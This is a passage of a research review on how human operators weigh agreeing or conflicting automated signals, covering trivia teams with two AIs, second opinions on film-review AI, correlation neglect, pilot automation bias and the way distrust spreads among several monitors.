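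The exception was when one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other AI had the right one. Teams failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of these cases, and in 81% when they had been confident in their first answer. When neither AI repeated the mistake and a right answer was available, teams failed to adopt it only 2.0% of the time.

The 64.5% and 81% figures come from very few cases (20 out of 31 and 17 out of 21). The 2.0% figure is much more reliable because it comes from 967 cases. Though few, the 31 cases account for about half of all the right AI answers that the teams failed to adopt.

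Gor and colleagues attribute the failures to confirmation bias, but sticking with a confirmed answer was usually a good policy. Their counts imply that teams had the right answer, with one AI backing it and the other not, at least 183 times. The 31 cases are those where the backed answer was wrong and the other AI was right. Excluding cases where everyone was wrong, an answer that one AI backed was right at least 85% of the time. Any team that followed this policy would occasionally have been wrong, and the 64.5% describes only the cases where the policy failed, so it can't show that teams gave confirmation too much weight.

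Agreement between the two AIs was even better evidence. Teams changed their answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer, but 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed and one was right. In 375 cases the teams adopted an answer that both AIs gave, and they were right every time. However, the analysis left out questions where neither the team nor either AI had the right answer. Trivia questions, unlike plain alerts, have many possible wrong answers, which makes agreement more convincing.

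The paper's detailed results do not support its claim that teams abandoned right answers more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong one. Teams gave up a right answer 11 times in all, each time when the AIs disagreed with each other. The figure above 10% comes from cases where neither AI backed the team's right answer (8 out of 62).

This was an observational study, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the pattern. A question that fools both a team of experts and an AI is probably unusually misleading, and teams might have kept their answers on such questions even without the AI's agreement.

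### When a second opinion contradicts the AI

Disagreement had a large effect in an earlier set of experiments. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked US crowd workers to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave its verdict on each of 20 reviews and was right on 15. Some participants also saw the verdict of another crowd worker, who had judged the review without seeing the AI's answer.

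The first experiment had 428 participants. Three groups saw second opinions from workers who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group. All three groups followed the AI less often than people who saw no second opinion.

The next table shows results for the workers who agreed with the AI most often. The percentages come from converting the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model and describe a typical participant and review.

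| Second opinion | Right AI advice followed | Wrong AI advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| Agrees with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Disagrees with the AI | 67% | 55% |

A second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people less likely to follow it, whether the AI was right or wrong. Agreement did not make them more likely to follow the AI than if they had seen no second opinion, and when the AI was wrong, agreement made them less likely to follow it, which is hard to explain.

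Some of the drop after disagreement was warranted. The workers in this group agreed with the AI on 82% of the reviews it got right and 60% of those it got wrong. By Bayes' theorem, their disagreement lowered the chance that the AI was right from 75% to about 57%, and their agreement raised it to about 80%.

Participants were much more clearly miscalibrated about the workers who agreed with the AI least often, reacting strongly to disagreement that was almost no evidence of an AI error. These workers agreed with the AI on 31% of the reviews it got right and 27% of those it got wrong, so their disagreement lowered the chance that the AI was right only from 75% to about 74%. They were right on only about 42% of the reviews. But when they disagreed with the AI, the typical participant's chance of following its advice fell from 87% to 73% when the advice was right, and from 79% to 49% when it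 was wrong.

Second opinions did not significantly change overall accuracy in this experiment. Among people who saw second opinions from the workers with the highest agreement, the share of wrong advice they followed fell by 12 percentage points, and the share of right advice they followed fell by 6. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, these changes roughly cancelled out. The same changes would have improved accuracy if the AI had been right less than about two-thirds of the time, and reduced it if the AI had been right more often than that.

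A second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of the second opinion mattered. The researchers told some participants that it came from another AI trained with a different algorithm, although it still came from a crowd worker. The label made no significant difference. People again followed the main AI less in every group that saw second opinions, and two of the four groups became less accurate. This suggests that people react similarly to a contradicting AI and a contradicting person. But the experiment didn't include the errors that two real AIs might share.

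In a third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request second opinions and the rest got none. Only about a third of those with the option used it. The 31 people who requested opinions from the workers with the highest agreement followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% among similar people without the option. They did not reject right advice significantly more often. This looks promising, but people who ask for help may differ from those who don't in ways that matching on age, education and similar traits doesn't account for.

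All three experiments share a serious limitation. The reviews were nearly 300 words long, but participants spent only about five to eight seconds on each, so few can have read them properly. Participants probably relied on the short verdicts instead, which could have made a contradicting opinion unusually influential.

### Why the studies differ on disagreement

The studies seem to contradict each other, since showing people the disagreement had no effect for used cars but reduced trust in the AI for film reviews. This conflict is partly resolved when all the results are compared with the same baseline. The table shows how much more or less often people followed advice than when they saw no second signal.

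| Task and advice | Change when signals agreed | Change when signals disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Used cars, right advice | +9 percentage points | +1 |
| Used cars, wrong advice | +13 | −1 |
| Film reviews, right advice | −4 | −20 |
| Film reviews, wrong advice | −9 | −24 |
| Income, switching to the majority | +30 | −10 |
| Reoffending, switching to the majority | +23 | −5 |
| Dating, switching to the majority | +20 | −8 |

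In every row, people followed the advice more when the signals agreed than when they disagreed. The studies differ mainly in whether agreement pushed people towards the advice or disagreement pushed them away from it. The three panel tasks look more like the used-car experiment, because agreement had the larger effect. The effect sizes aren't strictly comparable, since the panel figures cover only cases where people first disagreed with the AIs and are based on comparisons between different groups of people.

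One likely reason for the difference is that agreement had little room to raise how often people followed correct advice in the film-review experiment. With no second signal, they already followed it about 87% of the time, compared with about 70% in the used-car experiment. This doesn't explain why following fell, though.

The experiments also differed in which signals disagreed. In the used-car experiment, two parts of one system disagreed, but the system still gave an overall verdict that seemed to take both into account. One of the parts still supported that verdict, and participants may have assumed that the system had already settled the conflict. In the film-review experiment, a person directly contradicted the AI and nobody else supported the AI, so participants had to settle the conflict themselves.

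Lu and colleagues suggest that participants also used the overall level of agreement as a rough guide to the AI's accuracy. If so, frequent disagreement would have lowered their trust even on reviews where the second opinion agreed with the AI. This fits the negative figures in the table, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

The time people spent on each item could also have mattered. In the used-car experiment, people had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, which had photographs and specifications they could judge for themselves. Someone who has formed their own view of a car may care less that two parts of the AI disagree than someone who has barely read a review and has little besides the AI to rely on.

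No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so the relative importance of each explanation is unknown. An operator who sees two detectors disagree might ignore the conflict or lose trust in both, depending on how the display presents the disagreement.

### From advice to rare alerts

These experiments resemble reviewing an AI monitor's alerts in that a person has to decide whether to believe an automated verdict when another signal supports or contradicts it. Lu and colleagues mention a close example from computer security, in which an analyst forms an opinion on an alert before passing it to a manager for the final decision.

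The largest difference is the base rate. Half of the used cars were overpriced, and the AI was right 75% of the time, whereas many monitors produce mostly false alerts.

Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alerts, of which 150 are true (a PPV of 15%), and showing people that signals agree changes their behaviour as much as it did in the used-car experiment. They would follow 14 more of the true alerts, but also 106 more of the 850 false ones. The share of right decisions would fall from about 42% to 33%, whereas it rose among the car buyers. Real operators would probably follow fewer alerts to begin with, as people in alarm experiments did when the PPV was low.

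Agreement can also be much more informative when problems are rare. In the earlier example, agreement from a second independent monitor raised the probability of a real problem from 15% to 77%, so an operator who gave it no extra weight would be making a serious mistake. The used-car experiment can't show whether people would give such agreement too much weight or too little. To find out, researchers would have to vary how informative the agreement is and see whether people's responses change to match.

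An adviser also gives a verdict on every case, while a monitor is mostly silent. None of the four studies reports separately how people responded to "problem" and "no problem" verdicts, so they can't show whether agreement affects compliance with alerts more than reliance on silence. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants and the trivia teams committed to an answer before seeing the AIs' answers. An operator often has no opinion until the alert arrives, so they have no first answer to defend.

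Experience could make operators better calibrated than these participants. The car buyers judged 16 cars without learning any of the answers. The trivia teams competed for points over several rounds, and when the two AIs disagreed, the teams went from picking the right AI answer 27% of the time to 75%. People can apparently learn which signals to believe if they find out the outcomes. Operators may learn more slowly, because real problems are rare and operators often get no feedback on the alerts they reject.

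Finally, operators can often look for better evidence, as people did in Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant experiments. The car buyers could study a listing but could not tell from it whether the price was fair. Agreement between AI signals probably influences people most when they have no better evidence to check, or are too busy to check it.

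## Why do people take weak or absent confirmation as proof?

The experiments on agreement between AIs show that people follow an AI's advice more often when another AI agrees with it, but not why they do. People might count one piece of evidence twice, take agreement as a sign of accuracy, go along with a majority, or notice only what fits a view they already hold. They might also follow an alert without looking for confirmation at all. Most of the evidence comes from students and pilots using simpler machines than AI monitors, and it is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

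### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating repeated information as if it were new. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested for it after telling participants exactly how the information was repeated, so that ignorance of the repetition could not explain any neglect. The participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but imprecise estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. Anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the other three from the averages, so both groups had the same information.

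In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who simply averages those numbers gets 9.88, because A's estimate now has 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. In general:

correct belief = average of the four estimates

belief under full correlation neglect = (A's estimate + average of the four estimates) ÷ 2

The mistake makes beliefs too high when A's estimate is high and too low when it is low. It also wastes information, since the resulting belief is only as precise as an average of about 2.3 independent estimates.

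Participants did ten of these tasks and earned more for accurate answers. Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (no neglect) to 1 (full neglect). With 47 people in each group, the median score was 0.05 for those who saw the four separate estimates and 0.68 for those who saw the averages, according to their online appendix. People who saw the averages earned about €2.70 less, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy. Most of them scored near 0 or 1, meaning they either corrected for the repetition or just averaged what they saw.

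When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the pay for accuracy, people spent longer on the tasks but neglected the correlation just as much, so laziness is not a good explanation. Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. In another version, people switched between repeated and separate estimates and had to keep track of which they were seeing. This lowered the average neglect score by about 0.25, although the sums were no easier. A hint to think carefully about where the averages came from reduced neglect by about as much.

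Neglect disappeared when there were only two computers and one average, a very easy version because the average was itself the right answer. When the researchers added two redundant messages, the mean score rose by 0.34, even though the right answer was still on the screen.

The bias also varies in size. The median score was 0.68 in the original four-computer task but 0.24 and 0.39 in two other versions, one of which differed mainly in letting people choose when to start.

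These results are mildly reassuring for someone with one alert and one supporting signal, since people coped with a simple overlap when they knew about it. But operators are seldom told about an overlap so clearly. Someone who sees an alert on a map, in a written summary and in a colleague's message may have to work out alone that all three came from one detector. Experience may not teach them to do this. In a market experiment with the same kind of information, traders saw the true value and their own profits after every round, but learned little if anything about the repetition.

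### Feeling surer when sources agree

Repeated information also looks more consistent than it is. In the example, the separate estimates ranged from 0 to 12, while the second group's numbers ranged only from 6 to 12. Enke and Zimmermann's design always halves the range, because each average lies halfway between A's estimate and another computer's. Someone who judges accuracy by how closely the numbers agree would think their own estimate twice as precise, despite learning nothing more. Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1973 that correlated sources tend to agree and can create an "illusion of validity".

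David Budescu and colleagues found that when people combine opinions that may overlap, they feel more confident the more those opinions agree. As Enke and Zimmermann point out, these experiments left it unclear how the opinions were related and did not reward accurate confidence ratings. That makes it hard to call the extra confidence a mistake, because agreement is a reason to be somewhat surer when the sources might be independent. Tsuchiya and Baba's income task gives clearer evidence of a mistake, because a unanimous panel of AIs raised people's confidence without making their answers more accurate.

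In an estimation task, counting the same evidence twice shifts people's answer, while apparent agreement makes them more confident in it. With a yes-or-no alert, the two errors look the same because both make people overestimate the chance that the alert is true.

### Going along with the majority

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people follow others because they think the others know something, from normative conformity, in which people go along to avoid standing out, whatever they privately believe. Both appeared in Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, where some people agreed with a unanimous group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line. Afterwards, some of them said they had doubted their own eyes, while others said they hadn't wanted to be different.

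Conformity seems more likely to be informational than normative when the majority consists of machines. Unanimous AIs made people more compliant but also more confident, and a wish to fit in would not explain the added confidence. Giving the AIs human faces and names, which might have added social pressure, had no detectable effect on switching. Normative pressure could be stronger in a control room where a supervisor has already endorsed the alert, but those experiments didn't test that.

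People may also defer to a computer as an authority. Aviation Today, a trade publication, lists this as one possible reason pilots follow false messages, on the theory that people think computers are smarter than they are. It also suggests that a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume, without any special faith in the computer, that it has detected something they missed.

### Confirming a view already held

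An alert tells people what to look for before they examine the data, so haze they would otherwise have ignored can start to look like smoke. People go wrong when they ask only whether the haze fits a fire, and not how often it appears without one. Suppose 15% of flagged images contain a fire, and haze is visible in 60% of those and 50% of the rest. Seeing haze should raise the probability of a fire from 15% to only about 17%, but someone who expects a fire may treat it as proof.

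There is little evidence that AI advice leads people to take weak or absent confirmation as proof. In Gor and colleagues' trivia study, teams usually kept a wrong answer when one AI gave the same answer, but keeping a confirmed answer was generally a good policy. The best evidence that expectations can lead people to supply missing confirmation is what pilots remembered after a false fire warning.

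### The engine fire that wasn't there

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked experienced pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits to fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. In one case it falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, according to Aviation Today. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

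Mosier and colleagues reported that many of the pilots also remembered supporting cues that had not been present. The pilots may have reasoned backwards that they would not have shut down an engine because of a message alone, so they must have seen other evidence. If the false memory formed after the decision, it can't have caused the shutdown, but it could still mislead an investigator who asks whether the pilot checked, and it could make the pilot trust the next message more.

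Nearly everyone made the same mistake, so this result alone can't show how much the automation contributed. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an earlier simulator study that had a comparison group. When an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75% of them did so. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine.

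### How often students followed a wrong prompt

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes five studies with students that help explain the pilots' behaviour. In the first, 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

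The aid gave the right instruction on 88 of the 100 events, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Skitka doesn't report how students without the aid did on the six events where the aid's instruction was wrong, but their total implies that they got nearly all of them right.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
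|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | about 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Total | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Researchers call these misses omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors, which means they followed the aid when it was wrong. They followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six, although a glance at the gauges or map would have exposed the error.

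They did better overall because the aid was usually right. With the same habits, they would have lost that advantage if the aid had missed about 10% of events and given wrong instructions on another 10%.

Students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so overrating it doesn't explain their errors. On average, they thought its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was about 94%. Still, those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong instructions, and this was the strongest correlation (0.66). But students answered these questions afterwards, so some may have been trying to make sense of their own behaviour.

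### Not looking, not taking it in and misremembering

Someone who follows a false alert may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked without taking it in, as people do when they glance at a clock and still don't know the time. They may also have seen the evidence, or its absence, and remembered it wrongly later. Skitka's simulator recorded only the buttons that students pressed, so researchers can't use its data to tell the first two failures apart. They can't use a questionnaire to do so either if people remember cues that were never there.

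People may also notice the contradiction and side with the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias and consider it an unwarranted surrender of judgment. They use the term weak automation bias for following the machine without consulting the contrary evidence, which they consider closer to negligence.

To find out which form caused the commission errors, Skitka ran a study in which students didn't have to look for the conflicting information themselves. In three written scenarios, 70, 69 and 61 students read that a computer and gauges disagreed about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear reactor. They also read how reliable each source was and chose what to do. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their choices averaged 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. In the aircraft scenario, most students followed whichever source was more reliable.

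Skitka concludes that people in the simulator failed to check the gauges, rather than checking and dismissing them. That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. A student reading a paragraph about two conflicting sources is not flying an aircraft at the same time, and the written scenarios would also have prevented anyone from looking at the gauges without taking in the readings. The averages also don't rule out that some people deferred to the computer, since many students in the aircraft scenario leaned clearly towards one source or the other. Jovchevski and colleagues also mention earlier work by Skitka's group, in which believing that computers make better decisions strongly predicted compliance, even when the contradicting information was easy to see.

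Participants also preferred to act. In the reactor scenario, they chose to shut down about 68% of the time when the computer recommended it and the gauges looked normal, and about 69% of the time when the roles were reversed. Because most alerts call for some action, this preference could easily be mistaken for trust in the machine.

Skitka treats the students' preference for acting on the warning as a bias, but it may have been sensible. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and warns of overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and look normal. If their errors are unrelated and overheating was as likely as not beforehand, there is still about a 31% chance that the reactor is overheating. Shutting it down would cut off electricity for some hours, which is much better than a 31% chance of releasing radioactivity. The chance would be far lower at a realistic base rate,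 but the students didn't have one. They were also less inclined to act when acting was dangerous. In the car scenario, they no longer preferred pulling over when the driver was in an unsafe part of town.

### A second person, training and accountability

A second person should help if the two people miss different things. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again stayed silent on six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions, and pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

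However, the pairs were not quite two full observers, because only the "pilot" could press the buttons and the "co-pilot" had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through. Each may also have left the watching to the other, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes as people working alone. She also mentions a parallel study in which pairs of professional pilots made the same kinds of errors as the pairs in the main experiment, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

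Neither telling people to verify the aid's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each one had a clear effect. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% after ordinary training and 55% after being told that they must verify. The training made no difference to how many unannounced events they missed. The journal article on the experiment, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports the same pattern. A likely reason is that trained people remember to check when they see a wrong instruction, but have nothing to prompt them when the aid is silent.

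The evidence that accountability makes people check automation more is mixed. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes one experiment with students and another with commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In the pilot experiment, making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

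### When not checking is reasonable

Following a usually correct alert without checking can be the right decision when time is short. If a check would reveal the truth, it is worth making first only when:

(1 − PPV) × harm of a needless response > PPV × harm of the delay + effort of checking

A real problem does more damage while the person checks. At a PPV of 94%, checking is justified only if a needless response would be at least about 16 times as harmful as the delay, even if the check takes no effort. A pilot who thinks an engine is burning could reasonably decide that a few seconds matter, although shutting down a healthy engine is dangerous too.

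Jovchevski and colleagues accept part of this defence. They don't count an error as automation bias if an unreasonable workload caused it, or if the person had no evidence available that contradicted the machine.

The defence works better for the events that Skitka's students missed than for the wrong instructions they followed. To catch an event that the aid had not announced, they would have had to watch the gauges and map constantly, which the aid was meant to spare them. They could have caught a wrong instruction just by looking at one gauge or the map when the instruction appeared. There is also little sign that the attention they saved helped them, because they followed the moving target no better than students without the aid.

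The pilots' questionnaire is stronger evidence of a bias, because the pilots broke a rule they endorsed. But people answering at leisure may give the textbook answer, which may not be the rule they would defend when facing a fire warning.

A better test would vary the PPV, the time available and the harm of each mistake. People using a reasonable shortcut would check more when checking is worthwhile according to the formula, while people with a bias would change how much they check very little. Researchers would also need to record where people looked and ask them immediately what they had seen, before the outcome or their own decision could affect their memory.

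Manzey and colleagues' participants checked less when they were busier, which might be sensible, but how often they checked did not always match what a check was worth. Divided attention can't be the full explanation either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading medical scans. They also describe an experiment in which wrong advice from a decision-support system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, even though the evidence was in front of them.

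## Does an unreliable monitor change trust in a reliable one beside it?

In most experiments, people trusted a reliable automated aid less when an unreliable one worked beside it. The effect was often only partial, though, and in one study trust in the reliable aids rose. Whether people believe an alert depends partly on what they think of the monitor that raised it, so the performance of nearby monitors may also matter. These experiments used simulated gauges, drones and smart-home assistants, not real AI monitors.

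### One opinion or several

Mator and Piper set out the two main hypotheses in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*. Under component-specific trust, people judge each aid only by its own record. Under system-wide trust, errors by one aid also affect trust in the others. In the strictest version, people form a single estimate for the whole set.

There is plenty of room between these extremes. One simple way to describe it is:

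perceived reliability of an aid = (1 − w) × its own reliability + w × average reliability of the set

If w is 0, people judge each aid separately, and if w is 1, they hold a single opinion of the whole set. With one aid that is always right and another that is right 75% of the time, a w of 1 would make both seem 87.5% reliable. With seven perfect aids and one that is right 70% of the time, all eight would seem about 96% reliable. Each perfect aid would seem about four percentage points less reliable than it is, while the bad one would seem about 26 points more reliable. In a large set with one bad monitor, strict averaging would therefore raise trust in that monitor more than it would lower trust in each of the good ones.

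### From two gauges to eight

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people watch two gauges while following a moving target in a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Keller and Rice concluded that participants combined their experience of both aids into a single estimate for the whole system. Describing this study in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) report that the aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, depending on the condition. They also note that the sample was small and that the unreliable aid made up half of the system.

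Rice and Geels addressed the second weakness in 2010 by using four gauges, with three perfect aids for every imperfect one. They also removed the flying task and had the imperfect aid miss faults instead of raising false alarms. Distrust still spread to the perfect aids, so a heavy workload can't fully explain this effect.

Telling people about the aids only partly helped them judge each one separately. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes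 a similar result from Walliser, de Visser and Shaw. Feedback on each component stopped people from trusting all the components equally, but one unreliable component still reduced trust in the reliable ones.

False alarms from an unreliable monitor seem to reduce trust in the reliable ones beside it more than misses do. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013), people monitored eight gauges with the help of eight aids. Seven aids were always right, and the eighth was right 70% of the time and produced either false alarms or misses. Both kinds of error reduced trust in the seven perfect aids, but false alarms affected both compliance with alerts and reliance on silence more than misses did. Rice and colleagues describe the same result from a 2013 article by Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark. The two publications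 probably report the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

According to Lopez and colleagues' review of this research, people who generalise their distrust from one aid to others can respond more slowly, perform worse and spend more time checking aids that are working properly.

Lopez and colleagues use "system-wide trust" for any influence of one component on trust in another, so the term can make the effect sound more complete than it is. The gauge experiments are good evidence that people's opinions of neighbouring aids affect one another, but weaker evidence that people hold a single opinion of all the aids.

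### Can a good monitor lend credit to a poor one?

Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, tested whether a less reliable aid changes trust in a more reliable one, and vice versa. In the main experiment, 329 people searched two video feeds for terrorists, unconscious civilians and bombs. Except in a control group, each feed had its own agent that recommended an answer. Some people had two agents that were right 75% of the time, some had two that were right 95% of the time, and others had one of each. Ross didn't tell them how reliable the agents were.

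The table shows average trust on a nine-point scale and how often people's answers matched the agent's.

| Agent | Trust, equally good partner | Trust, mixed pair | Agreement, equally good partner | Agreement, mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 75% of the time | 5.59 | 6.03 | 77% | 77% |
| Right 95% of the time | 7.07 | 6.84 | 85% | 83% |

People trusted the poor agent somewhat more when it had a good partner, and they agreed with the good agent slightly less often when it had a poor one. Both differences were small and only just statistically significant. People also trusted the good agent less when its partner was poor, but that drop could have been chance, and their agreement with the poor agent hardly changed. A good monitor may therefore increase people's trust in a poor one without making them follow it more.

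In the mixed pair, the gap in trust between the two agents shrank from about 1.5 points to 0.8, which corresponds to a w of roughly 0.45. If people had held a single opinion of the pair, they would have trusted both agents equally. The agreement rates can't support a similar estimate, because someone who ignored both agents and just watched the videos would still agree more often with the one that was usually right.

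Ross told some participants that their two agents were students, others that they were robots of the same type, and others that they were robots of different types. She expected the matching robots to influence each other's ratings most and the students least. The trust ratings showed the opposite order, and the agreement rates barely differed. Each combination of agent type and reliability had about 33 people, so neither result is strong evidence about whether similar-looking monitors are harder to judge separately.

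Her results also fit the finding that false alarms reduce trust more than misses do. People agreed with an agent's next correct recommendation 80% of the time after it raised a false alarm, compared with 95% after a miss. However, both figures are for the agent that made the mistake, not its partner.

### When distrust should spread

It is reasonable for one monitor's failure to reduce trust in another somewhat, because the failure can be evidence about both. Suppose two monitors run the same software, which is equally likely to be a good version (90% of alerts true) or a poor one (50% true). Before seeing any alerts, an operator should expect 70% of them to be true. If one monitor then gives a false alert, the chance that the software is the poor version rises to 83%, and the operator should expect only 57% of the other monitor's alerts to be true. If the monitors had nothing in common,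 the false alert should not change trust in the other one.

People may distinguish to some extent between an unreliable monitor and a reliable one beside it. Ross describes a 1996 study by Muir and Moray in which people supervised a simulated industrial process. Distrust of one automated component spread to components related to it in structure, function or cause, but not to the whole system.

In two online surveys by Rice and colleagues, a fault in one device reduced people's trust in others. In the first, 94 Americans imagined an airline flight, and those whose oxygen masks dropped by mistake reported less trust in the plane's other automated devices, including the autopilot and landing gear. In the second, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and a faulty low-fuel light reduced trust in devices such as the cruise control and antilock brakes. Rice and colleagues treat the devices as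 presumably unrelated, but the results are hard to interpret because a passenger might sensibly suspect that an airline with faulty oxygen masks neglects its maintenance.

Emotion may also contribute. In both surveys, the only personal characteristic that predicted how far distrust spread was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail. It explained about a fifth of the variation. The researchers tested about a dozen characteristics on small groups, which often produces chance findings, but this one is more credible because it appeared in both surveys.

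### Helping people keep monitors apart

Making monitors look different doesn't seem to stop distrust of one from spreading to the others. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which people worked with four drones that either looked alike or differed in colour, wing shape and size. Distrust spread in both groups.

Experience with a system might do more to help people judge each component separately. Lopez and colleagues point out that Lee and Moray found component-specific trust in early experiments where people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over several days. Most later studies gave people less than an hour with the system.

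*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports a similar result from a study of 13 experienced fighter pilots. The pilots supervised four drones on each of six simulated flights, and one drone misbehaved on four of the flights. Their trust in the other drones did not fall significantly. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no clear difference.

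The researchers think the pilots' expertise explains the result, but they had no inexperienced group for comparison. A study of 13 people could also easily miss a moderate effect. The pilots had unusually clear information about which drone was at fault. Mator and Piper say the drone visibly lagged behind the formation, and if a pilot didn't report this within 20 seconds, a controller told them over the headset.

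Lopez and colleagues had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the others had a different voice and name for each room. The systems in all four rooms worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living-room system failed 40% of the time and announced each failure.

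| | Living room, before | Living room, after | Other rooms, before | Other rooms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust out of 100, one voice | 47 | 21 | 46 | 65 |
| Trust out of 100, four voices | 45 | 24 | 45 | 42 |
| Share of trials automated, one voice | 35% | 28% | 34% | 51% |
| Share of trials automated, four voices | 35% | 22% | 36% | 35% |

When each of the four rooms had its own voice, students lost trust only in the living room, which had begun to fail. When the rooms shared one voice, students also lost trust in the living room but gained trust in the other three. Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices encouraged students to trust each room separately, because trust in the reliable rooms stayed the same in that condition.

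However, separate opinions of each room are useful only if they also become more accurate, and students with one voice were arguably better calibrated. The other rooms never failed, so trust in them should have risen with experience. By the end, students with one voice trusted those rooms 44 points more than the living room, compared with 18 points for students with four voices.

Trust may have risen because the reliable rooms looked better beside a bad one (a contrast effect), or because students needed time to learn that those rooms worked. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because no group used a system that stayed reliable throughout. Lopez and colleagues cite Ross for a similar rise, but that rise appeared only for supposedly human agents and could have been due to chance. The number of voices had no statistically clear effect on how often students used the automation,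 despite the differences in the table.

### A human adviser beside an automated one

An operator's second source is often a colleague. Pearson et al. (2016) noted that researchers had rarely studied people who have human and automated advisers at the same time.

In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, people screened X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and what they believed was another person. They often disregarded both. Among those who used the advice, people who liked the automation more than the human came to rely on it more during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither relative liking nor relative trust predicted which adviser they relied on. First impressions may therefore influence which adviser an operator relies on, at least until they have more experience. The finding concerns preferences between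 advisers, so it can't show whether one adviser's mistakes damage trust in the other.

Ross found that after an obvious mistake, people were less likely to follow the next correct recommendation if they thought the agent was human than if they thought it was a machine. Ross had expected people to forgive a human colleague more readily, and designers should not assume that they will.

### What blended trust would do to corroboration

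Suppose 80% of one monitor's alerts are true and 20% of another's are. If each raises 100 alerts and an operator trusts both monitors equally, every alert seems to have a 50% chance of being true. An operator who responds whenever that chance is above 40% will respond to all 200 alerts, including 80 false ones from the poor monitor. If the threshold is 60% instead, the operator will ignore all 200, including 80 true ones from the good monitor.

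A noisy monitor would do more damage because more of the alerts the operator sees would come from it. If the poor monitor raised 400 alerts instead of 100, only 32% of all the alerts would be true, and the operator would trust the good monitor less as a result. The operator would also give the two monitors equal weight when they agreed or disagreed, although their records differ greatly. Adding a poor second monitor could then make people respond worse to the good one, even if a careful operator could get some useful evidence from both.

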